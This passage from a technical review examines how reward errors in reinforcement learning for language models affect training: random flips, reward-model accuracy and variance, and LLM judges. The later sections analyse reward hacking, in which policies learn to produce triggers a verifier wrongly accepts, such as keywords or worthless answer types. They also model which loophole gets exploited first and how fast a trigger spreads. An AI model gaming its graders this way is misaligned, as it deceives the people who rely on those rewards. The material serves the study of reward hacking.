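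Rad and colleagues also tested a slightly misleading verifier, with a J of −0.1. Accuracy fell to 0.16 percent, much faster than their equation predicts for such a weak signal. They suggest that as the policy failed, its answers may have grown past the length limit. Those answers automatically received zero reward, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

### Why the unit of flipping matters

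At a given flip rate, flipping the rewards of whole groups or of single rollouts gives the same expected reward for every answer, the same J, and the same average update under Dr. GRPO. The two kinds of noise differ in how the errors combine within a group.

Plesner and colleagues show that reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. Flipping 10 percent of groups therefore leaves the update unchanged in 90 percent of groups and reverses it in the rest. If each reward in a group of 16 rollouts is instead flipped independently at the same rate, only about 19 percent of groups (0.9¹⁶) have no errors.

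The difference between group flips and independent flips is greatest when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. A group flip turns 16 ones into 16 zeros, but the advantages are zero in both cases, so the error has no effect. Independent flips instead remove the reward from one or two of the 16 right answers at random, and training then makes those answers less probable. If just one loses its reward, its advantage is −3.87. As the policy approaches a success rate of 90 percent, groups with only right answers become common, and independent flips keep changing behaviour that is already correct.

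A short calculation shows that, in large groups under Dr. GRPO, independent flips add f(1 − f) to the variance of the advantages, whatever the difficulty of the prompt. Group flips add 4f(1 − f) × p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. The two amounts are equal when p is 50 percent, but when p is 10 or 90 percent, group flips add only 36 percent as much variance as independent flips.

This argument does not apply to PPO, which Lv and colleagues used. PPO's critic cannot detect that a random flip has hit a question. If all four answers are wrong and the flip rewards them all, PPO makes all four more probable, whereas GRPO would not learn from the group. Errors in the same direction on all four answers also cannot average out within the question. Flipping whole questions may well be the harsher test under PPO, as Lv and colleagues assumed, but this does not make single-answer flips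 harmless.

Real verifiers probably fall between the two extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same problem, though part of this may reflect the problem's difficulty. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, about 33 times per problem by the last evaluation, so an error in one pass was usually absent from the next, whereas an error in the answer key recurs every time.

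### Can more rollouts make up for the noise?

Independent reward errors should average out over more rollouts. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra rollouts help in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.01. They varied the false positive and false negative rates separately from 0 to 50 percent, flipped the reward of each rollout individually, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model.

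More rollouts improved accuracy at all noise levels, but at 32 rollouts the noisy runs still trailed the clean ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that computation cannot replace a good verifier. This holds when both runs use the same number of rollouts, since clean runs also benefit from extra ones, but a noisy run can catch up with a clean run that uses fewer. In additional experiments with symmetric flips, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 30 percent flips and 64 rollouts than with clean rewards and four rollouts. The same was true of the smaller model with 40 percent flips.

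The number of extra rollouts needed to offset flipped rewards is roughly what theory predicts. By the earlier variance formula, on prompts that the policy solves half the time, offsetting 30 percent flips takes 6.25 times as many rollouts and offsetting 40 percent takes 25 times as many. On prompts that it solves 10 percent of the time, offsetting 30 percent flips takes about 16 times as many. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula for final accuracy to their results. For the smaller model, it implies multiples of about 6.4 for 30 percent flips and 28 for 40 percent, close to the theoretical values for half-solved prompts. The close match is probably partly luck, since the fitted formula is a rough fit to single runs and the larger multiple lies beyond the range of rollouts used to fit it.

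The study is a weaker test of "rate, not fate", which concerns the number of training steps, because every run made only one pass through the data. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped there because the training reward had levelled off well before the end of the pass. They found that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, but they did not study the trade-off between noise and training length.

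### False positives and false negatives at the same J

In the code experiments of Rad and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. GRPO's treatment of hard prompts may explain this. Suppose the policy is right 12.8 percent of the time on every prompt, its average at the start of training. With a false negative rate of 0.7 and no false positives, the verifier rewards about 4 percent of rollouts. It rewards none in 73 percent of groups of eight, so these groups produce no update. With a false positive rate of 0.7 and no false negatives, the verifier rewards 74 percent of rollouts, and only 9 percent of groups produce no update.

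The false positives produce more than three times as many updates as the false negatives, but the extra updates contain little information. The expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 0.60 with the false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives, so the average push towards right answers is slightly weaker with the false positives.

Rad and colleagues connect their result to a different part of their theory, the delay that false negatives cause late in training. But that delay would favour the verifier that makes only false positives, which is the opposite of what they found. It also applies to a policy that is almost always right, whereas theirs was never right more than about 21 percent of the time.

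If the explanation based on hard prompts is correct, the ranking should reverse for a policy that usually succeeds. The GSM8K study seems to support this at first, since Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives are more harmful than false positives. For the larger model, their formula even gives the highest accuracy at a false positive rate of 30 percent with no false negatives, above the accuracy with a perfect verifier.

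That conclusion is fragile. The same formula also predicts a benefit from false negatives: a 30 percent false positive rate alone adds 8.5 points, and a 27 percent false negative rate alone adds 7.9. The measured accuracies generally fell as either error rate rose, so both gains are probably artefacts of fitting a quadratic curve to results that drop steeply as J approaches zero. Mitsuhashi and colleagues themselves advise caution about the optimum. For the smaller model, the formula gives a loss of 6.1 points from 30 percent false positives and 2.1 points from 30 percent false negatives. The results for the two models are consistent with false positives hurting weak policies more, but one run per setting provides little evidence for this.

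Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design could not distinguish the effects of the two errors. For each group, they made two independent random draws, one to decide whether all passes would become failures and the other to decide whether all failures would become passes. If only one of these changes happens, every test-based reward in the group is the same, so the group provides no training signal about correctness. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of either outcome.

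Because of this flaw, the experiment measures how much scores vary by chance. Settings with swapped rates are practically equivalent, yet their peak scores differed by up to 2.6 points. Many of these comparisons are between single runs, where differences of that size can arise without any real effect.

### Why base models differ so much

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than Qwen in the experiments of Lv and colleagues. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate and theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen-2.5-3B, which is smaller than Llama, tolerated 40 percent flips, though it learned more slowly than the 7B version. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, arguing that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning ability a model already has, and that Llama has less of it than Qwen.

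Another of their experiments supports this account of Qwen. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model's score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.21 percent before declining. Most of the rise from 5 to over 70 percent therefore required no information about which answers were right.

This makes Qwen's tolerance of noise less impressive. Its peak was 5.6 points higher with accurate answer checking than with the phrase reward, but only 1.8 points higher when 40 percent of the checks were flipped. By that comparison, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers, even though the model kept 95 percent of its total improvement. The estimate is crude because it compares the peaks of separate runs.

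A weak starting point alone should only slow learning, so it doesn't fully explain Llama's collapse. Random updates may have eliminated the few right answers before the reward could reinforce them. If a policy is right 5 percent of the time and the verifier flips 30 percent of rewards, only about 11 percent of the rewarded answers are right. Without a KL penalty to pull it back, the policy may never recover the right answers it lost. Qwen started just as low but improved rapidly, so it spent little time at the low accuracy where this could happen.

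Llama did not collapse in every experiment. On MBPP, Plesner and colleagues found that Llama's score peaked at 0.651 with 10 percent group flips and 0.658 with clean rewards. However, the score with clean rewards had fallen to 0.505 by the end of training, so Llama was unstable in this set-up even without noise.

Model size has no consistent effect. On GSM8K, noise hurt the 0.5-billion-parameter model more than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but Plesner and colleagues found no reliable difference between the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. El Mansouri and colleagues found the widest range of losses, from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and setting, using single-answer flips in runs with a KL penalty and no clipping.

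## What happens when a trained reward model is 65, 75 or 85 percent accurate?

Unlike random flips, a trained reward model's errors depend on what an answer contains, and its scores also vary in how far they lie from the borderline. After their experiments with flipped rewards, Lv and colleagues therefore built three reward models of different accuracy and trained a policy with each.

### Three reward models for open-ended questions

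The experiment used HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 open-ended questions from Nvidia. Each comes with a chat history and two responses, which several annotators rated for helpfulness on seven levels. Lv and colleagues reduced the ratings to a binary label, 1 for the more helpful response and 0 for the other. They added a scoring output to Qwen-2.5-7B and trained it to predict the label from a single response by minimising the squared error. Accuracy on 2,000 held-out questions peaked at 85 percent. For the weaker reward models, they used copies saved at other points in the same training run, with accuracies of 75 and 65 percent.

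These labels are a slightly odd standard of correctness because each one depends on the other response in the pair. A mediocre response gets a 1 if its partner is worse, and a good one gets a 0 if its partner is better. A model that is given only one response at a time cannot predict such labels perfectly, so the labels may account for some of the 15 percent error.

Lv and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen-2.5-7B as the policy for 200 steps of PPO, with largely the same settings as in mathematics. The policy reasoned first and then wrote its response between two tags, and the reward model scored only that response. For the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained policies' responses to 200 held-out questions, judging each pair in both orders. Lv and colleagues did not use the best reward model as the judge because the policy might have learned to exploit it. Three graduate students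 also compared the responses, and they called fewer ties than GPT-4o but reached much the same results.

The policy trained with the 85 percent accurate reward model had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 4 points against the policy trained with the 75 percent model, and about 25 points against the one trained with the 65 percent model.

With 200 questions, the standard error of a net win rate is about 5 points if half the comparisons are ties and 7 points if none are. The 4-point lead could therefore be chance, but a true lead of more than 10 points is also possible. The 25-point lead is too large to put down to sampling error, although neither standard error includes the variation between training runs. Lv and colleagues conclude that the policy is fairly robust to noise in the reward model, though less so than in mathematics. For the drop from 85 to 75 percent accuracy, the data show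 only that any loss was too small for this test to detect. The comparisons were between trained policies, so they don't show whether the 65 percent model improved the original policy at all.

Lv and colleagues found a similar 5-point gap between the two better reward models with a 3-billion-parameter policy, but only after they added a bonus for reasoning phrases. Without the bonus, the policy's answers shrank to a few tokens.

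### Was the reward binary?

The labels were binary, but PPO apparently used the reward model's raw scores. Lv and colleagues describe no step that converts the scores to 0 or 1. They use a cut-off of 0.5 only in their later experiment with reasoning phrases, to decide which responses qualify for the bonus. They also attribute part of their result to the spread of the scores, which makes sense only if the policy received the raw scores.

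The three accuracies therefore describe a classifier with a cut-off, whereas the policy trained on the raw scores. Suppose that a good response scores 0.52 and a bad one 0.48. A cut-off at 0.5 would turn these scores into rewards of 1 and 0, although they differ by only 0.04. It would also magnify mistakes. A bad response that scores 0.51 would get a reward of 1 with the cut-off, but with raw scores it would have hardly any advantage over responses with similar scores.

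If a cut-off turned the scores into binary rewards and the errors were symmetric, the models with 65, 75 and 85 percent accuracy would have a J of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The earlier formulas would then apply, provided the errors were random. If the policy received the raw scores, the false positive and false negative rates do not describe its reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about binary rewards.

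### More errors, or scores that are too close together?

Lv and colleagues suggest two causes for the poor result at 65 percent, one of which is the number of errors. The 85 percent model is only 1.3 times as accurate as the 65 percent model, but the weaker model misjudges more than twice as many responses (35 percent instead of 15 percent).

The second ten-point drop in accuracy seems to have done much more harm than the first, and the signal-to-noise ratio fits this pattern better than the error rate does. For a thresholded reward with symmetric random errors and equal numbers of good and bad answers, the number of rollouts needed for an equally reliable update is proportional to 1/J². That number doubles between 85 and 75 percent accuracy and rises 2.8-fold between 75 and 65 percent. The error rate rises by two thirds over the first drop and by only two fifths over the second.

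The other suggested cause is that the weaker models' scores cluster around 0.5, even for responses they classify correctly. On a validation set, the variance of the scores was 0.194 for the 85 percent model, 0.116 for the 75 percent model and 0.067 for the 65 percent model. The maximum variance for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.25, when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

These two causes are hard to separate, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge, and may be largely the same. When a model trained on squared error has no information about a response, its best prediction is 0.5, so poor discrimination produces bunched scores. In a perfectly calibrated model, 70 percent of the responses scored at 0.7 have the label 1, and likewise for other scores. A short calculation shows that such a model's average score gap between good and bad responses is four times the variance of its scores. That would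 give gaps of 0.77, 0.46 and 0.27, close to the J values of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The match is rough because the real models were not perfectly calibrated. The 85 percent accurate model had a variance of 0.194, and a calibrated model with that variance would have to be at least 89 percent accurate.

Thresholding the 65 percent model's scores would test whether their bunching or the model's errors limited the policy's performance. If the model accepts about half of all responses, thresholding would raise the variance of its scores to nearly 0.25 without changing which responses it accepts. If the policy then did much better, the bunching was the cause, while little or no improvement would mean the errors were.

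### Why reward variance affects the speed of learning

Researchers had questioned accuracy as a measure of reward models before this experiment. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which Lv and colleagues cite, found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offered a mathematical explanation for such results.

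Accuracy here means the share of pairs of answers that the reward model ranks in the right order. It does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.49 has perfect accuracy, but no answer's advantage exceeds 0.02. Reward variance measures how spread out the scores are. It is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the current policy's answers to one prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

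Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes learning slow, however accurate the reward model is. The gradient shrinks along with the variance, and so do its higher derivatives, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training is under way. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

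This guarantee is mild because of the exponent. The variance of the 85 percent model was 2.9 times that of the 65 percent model, yet the lower bound on training time is only 1.4 times as high for the 65 percent model, though the real slowdown may be larger. Lv and colleagues also measured variance across responses to many different questions, while the theorem concerns differences between the policy's answers to the same question. A reward model could score all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard ones low, which would give a high overall variance but almost no learning signal.

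The theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, with no rescaling. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can enlarge small differences between scores, along with the errors in them. Razin and colleagues still found the predicted relationship in experiments with sampled gradients and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, training on a reward model with a higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

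High variance does not help on its own, however. On hard prompts, as shown earlier, random flips raise the variance of a binary reward while shrinking the average gradient. The theorem shows that too little variance slows learning, but it does not guarantee that variance from errors helps.

A second theorem by Razin and colleagues shows how weakly accuracy and learning speed can be linked. It covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it much faster. The inaccurate model may rank as few as 2/n of all pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible answers. A model that ranks the best answer first and all the others in reverse order has exactly this accuracy, and it still directs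 the policy to the best answer.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. A reward model may separate the answers that a weak policy tends to give but score all of a stronger policy's answers alike. No score that ignores the policy, such as accuracy or variance on a fixed test set, can show this difference.

### When a wrong reward helps

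In April 2026, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, went further and sorted reward errors by their effect on the true reward. They analysed a simplified policy facing a single prompt, with exact gradients. In the simplest case, where answers do not influence each other, the policy's preference for an answer changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

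An answer must therefore be both fairly probable and better than average to gain much probability. So a wrong reward has little effect on an answer the policy almost never gives. If the wrong reward is still below the policy's initial average reward, the answer will usually lose probability, which does little harm unless it was one of the best answers.

Errors can help when the policy is likely to get stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose it gives an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1 percent of the time, a mediocre answer (0.6) 30 percent of the time, and worthless answers (0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.19. Training favors each answer according to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.008, for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 0.41, or about 0.12, for the mediocre one, which is 15 times as much. As the mediocre answer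 becomes more common, the average approaches 0.6 and progress towards the excellent answer nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer becomes more likely.

The same mechanism creates a harmful error that falls short of outright reward hacking. If a reward model gives a middling score to a worthless but common answer, the policy can keep producing that answer for a long time, even though the best answer still scores highest.

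This kind of beneficial error cannot occur when the true reward is strictly 0 or 1, because there are no mediocre answers. It can occur when a binary reward stands in for graded quality, as helpfulness labels do. Tao and colleagues object that all-or-nothing checks give partly correct answers too little credit. But Shang and colleagues show that giving such credit can slow learning if the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

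They also built versions of ranking accuracy that weight the harmful errors more heavily. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### What happened with other judges

In addition to their flipping experiments on MBPP, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. They tried two Qwen3 models as the verifier, with one run each. With the 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests, and ended at 0.869. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. This last run is better described as a decline, though Gupta and Joshi list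 it as a plateau.

Each verifier accepted more than 90 percent of its own policy's correct outputs, so wrongly rejected answers cannot explain much of the difference. The smaller verifier had lower precision, though precision also depends on the policy's success rate. Even with this poor verifier, the policy finished well above its starting score of 0.487.

Judge errors seem to have done more harm in a mathematics experiment in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using judges that also saw the reference answer. Four of the judges were language models, with accuracies of 61, 81, 92 and 95 percent on a benchmark of 2,000 answers, half of them right, whose labels human annotators had checked. The two best of these judges brought significant gains. Yan and colleagues say only that the weaker ones "may even degrade the model's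 capability", but Gupta and Joshi, describing the same experiment, report that judges with 81 percent accuracy or less pushed the policy below its starting point. The experiment tested one policy and no judge between 81 and 92 percent, so it does not locate a precise threshold.

This result conflicts with the simple theory of random errors. Because the benchmark is balanced, an accuracy of 81 percent means a J of 0.62, which should slow learning without reversing it. Either the errors were systematic, or the judge was much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark. The second explanation is plausible because the same judge was right only 51.5 percent of the time on a harder set of 1,000 answers that strong judges disagreed about. Rejecting every answer in that set would have been right 70.9 percent of the time.

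The outcome also depended on the judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), where accuracy on 200 held-out problems stayed flat with a 7-billion-parameter judge and fell with weaker ones. The accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy fell from about 33 percent to 9 percent with one weak judge and to 2 percent with another.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, and their results suggest a different conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical questions from HealthBench, comparing up to 12 language-model judges for each policy size. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is a weighted sum of these binary verdicts. Accuracy here means agreement with three frontier models, which also scored the trained policies. The table shows selected results on hard questions,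 with J estimated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Judge used in training | Accuracy | J (approximate) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 4B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
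| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B are almost equally accurate, but training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced some of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B ruined all three. A judge with 65 percent accuracy improved every policy. Self-grading cannot fully explain Qwen3 8B's failure, because Qwen3 8B was the policy's own starting model in only one of the three cases. Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause. One clue may be that Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2 percent of the criteria in an initial screening, the highest rate among the 12 judges. The runs were not repeated under controlled conditions, so small differences in the table mean little.

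### Why no accuracy threshold carries over

An accuracy of 75 percent was enough for Lv and colleagues, 81 percent may have done harm for Yan and colleagues, and 65 percent helped on HealthBench. These accuracies are measured against different standards. In mathematics, the standard is a correct answer that annotators can establish. On HealthBench, the three reference models agreed on only 84 to 91 percent of criteria, so a judge with 85 percent accuracy is about as close to them as they are to one another.

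Measured accuracy also depends on the types of answers in the test. Yan and colleagues found that a rule-based mathematics checker was 67 percent accurate overall, but 86 percent accurate on numerical answers and 52 percent on free text. The overall figure would be far too low for a training set with only numerical answers.

The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on how verdicts are turned into rewards. On a mathematics answer, one wrong verdict reverses the whole reward. A HealthBench reward combines many verdicts, on average 11 to 18 per task across the evaluation sets of Plesner and colleagues, so independent mistakes partly cancel. Shared mistakes do not cancel, and an accuracy figure does not distinguish them from independent ones.

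The result can depend on the policy even when the task and the judge are fixed. On a mixture of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions, training with Qwen3 Next 80B as the judge raised the 8B policy's score from 0.33 to 0.39 but lowered the 4B policy's from 0.38 to 0.31 and the 1.7B policy's from 0.29 to 0.25. On hard questions alone, the same training improved all three.

Whether a judge appears to have helped can also depend on how the policy is tested. In one experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training raised a policy's accuracy by 23 points when the policy was tested by sampling its answers at random, as in training. When it always chose the most probable next token, the gain was only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy give its most probable answers more consistently.

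Plesner and colleagues retrospectively tested the rule of choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80 percent accuracy. Averaged over medical, legal and financial tasks, this rule achieved 82 percent of the best judge's improvement for the 8B policy. On the mixed HealthBench questions, it achieved only 46 percent, while Gemma 4 26B, which falls just short of the threshold on those questions, achieved 99 percent. However, they singled out Gemma because the policies trained with it scored well, which they knew only after training.

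## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger the errors?

The HealthBench results show that judges of similar accuracy can produce very different policies. One possible reason is that when a verifier's errors are systematic rather than random, a policy can learn which wrong answers it accepts and produce more of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted systematic errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and measured the verifier's error rates throughout training.

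### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that can generate an unlimited supply, and a program computed the exact answers, so the clean reward was always available for comparison. Training lasted 500 steps and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per step. They chose the difficulty so that both models solved about 20 percent of problems at the start and about 90 percent after training with clean rewards.

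They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the verifier makes practically no errors throughout. It is delayed if the clean reward lags behind the ideal run's but ends at a similar value. It plateaus if the clean reward rises but settles at a lower value, and it collapses if the clean reward eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

The table shows how often the trained policies solved 500 new problems.

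| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejected right answers containing a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
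| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" understates the effect of random false negatives on OLMo, since that policy finished 13.5 points below the one trained with clean rewards. The other outcomes are clearer and were stable across three random seeds. A shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave the same pattern.

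### Why systematic false negatives did little harm

When the verifier rejected correct answers containing the formula marker, the policies stopped using the marker. The false negative rate then fell, and training continued almost as if the verifier were perfect.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a much harsher rule that rejected every right answer in English. The false negative rate was close to 1 at first, so J was close to 0, but this rule too only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language identification program misclassified as non-English.

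A verifier whose only errors are false negatives never rewards a wrong answer, so a policy that learns to avoid those errors must still solve the task to earn rewards. But if the verifier rejects every right answer in some field, the policy has no way to avoid the errors, so it gets no useful signal there and cannot improve.

### Accepting near misses

The verifier that accepted approximate answers caused a plateau. Within about 50 steps, its false positive rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost all the policy's wrong answers were close enough to earn a reward, so most groups contained only rewarded rollouts and every advantage in them was zero. Learning stopped because more precise answers earned no additional reward.

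Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. This stricter verifier had a lower false positive rate at the start, but it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest that it pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimation. Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and the verifier accepts anything from 1,000 to 1,100. A policy that typically misses by 30 gets more reward by aiming for 1,050 than for 1,000. If the verifier accepts 900 to 1,100 instead, the policy gets the most reward by aiming for 1,000.

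### Two keywords with opposite effects

The two keyword rules were equally crude, but one caused a plateau and the other a collapse. When Egashira and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had not only inserted the rewarded word but also adopted the behaviour that goes with it. "Certainly" typically opens a worked solution, which can still reach the right answer. "Python" presumably goes with writing a program, which does not help when nothing runs it.

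The policy trained with the "python" rule lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Given 16 attempts at each one, it solved 4.0 percent at least once, compared with 86.2 percent for the untrained Qwen model. The "Certainly" policy solved 90.0 percent, so it had kept its ability, but it may not have gained much. Just sampling the untrained model less randomly raised its single-attempt score from 20.6 to 53.3 percent, not far below the plateau at 64.3 percent.

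The starting policy matters as much as the rule. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" rule had no effect on it. But accepting near misses made this model collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01 percent. Egashira and colleagues think it collapsed because it could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing.

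### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. Take all rollouts that contain t, compute the advantage each would have with clean rewards, A*, and average:

C(t) = mean of A* over the rollouts that contain t

C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same problems, and negative if they are right less often. Suppose the policy solves every problem 20 percent of the time, so the clean reward has a standard deviation of 0.4. If answers with the trigger are right 30 percent of the time, C(t) is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.4 = 0.25. If they are right 15 percent of the time, it is −0.125.

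Egashira and colleagues sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained 51 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Of the 51 phrases, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 had a negative one.

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because the policy picked them up while learning to solve the problems. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear and did no harm. A "rare" phrase still appeared in about one answer in 20. The table gives one example of each kind.

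| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

A trigger's frequency affects whether it spreads, and its conditional advantage affects what happens to accuracy if it does. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of these two factors, but the examples do not support such a simple rule. Both phrases with a positive product did some damage. However, the product for "reason step by" is about twice as negative as the product for "let me verify", and "reason step by" destroyed the policy, which ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering, while "let me verify" did no visible damage.

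### Which error will the policy find first?

A different product does make good predictions. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies the frequency of a trigger by the share of answers with that trigger that the judge accepts. Multiplying this by the number of rollouts per step gives the trigger's exposure, which is the number of rewards that answers with the trigger initially receive per step.

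One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven language models as judges, and looked for 14 known types of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one type. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest initial frequency in only two. Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher, taking roughly half as many steps for each doubling of exposure.

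The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict which judges the policy would learn to exploit. On hard problems, identical starting policies learned to exploit a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers to these problems, so a worthless answer that was accepted scored well above its group's average and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where judges accepted nearly two thirds of answers, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

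However, Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the policy to give worthless answers occasionally. Without this fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of the 14 types, and no exploitation appeared in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which habit becomes more common when a policy already has several, but provides less evidence about how often such habits arise without such fine-tuning.

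### How a 1 percent trigger takes over

To see how a trigger spreads, suppose 1 percent of rollouts contain one. Their answers are always wrong, but the verifier always accepts them. It scores all other rollouts correctly. These are ordinary attempts with a success rate of *a* = 20 percent, which we hold fixed for now.

Let h be the share of rollouts with the trigger. They earn a reward of 1, ordinary attempts earn a on average, and the overall mean is h + (1 − h)a. The trigger therefore beats the mean by (1 − h)(1 − a), while ordinary attempts fall short of it by h(1 − a). In the simplified policy of Shang and colleagues, the preference for a behaviour changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The preference for the trigger then rises at the rate h(1 − h)(1 − a), and the preference for ordinary attempts falls equally fast. With a learning rate η, this gives

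dh/dt = 2η(1 − a)[h(1 − h)]²

The equation has the same form as the earlier one for random errors, except that the share of one kind of wrong answer now grows. If each step has 256 rollouts, the trigger starts with about 2.6 rewards per step. The formula Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs then predicts that the trigger's share will rise by five percentage points by around step 107. Setting η to match that prediction gives the following course.

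| Step | Rollouts with the trigger | ρ+ | J | Average reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 63 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 19.6% |
| 117 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 18.0% |
| 133 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 10.0% |
| 149 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.0% |

The trigger spreads very slowly at first, taking 63 steps to go from 1 to 2 percent of rollouts but only 32 to go from 10 to 90 percent. Its initial frequency therefore matters a lot. A trigger that started at 5 percent would reach half of all rollouts after about 30 steps instead of 133.

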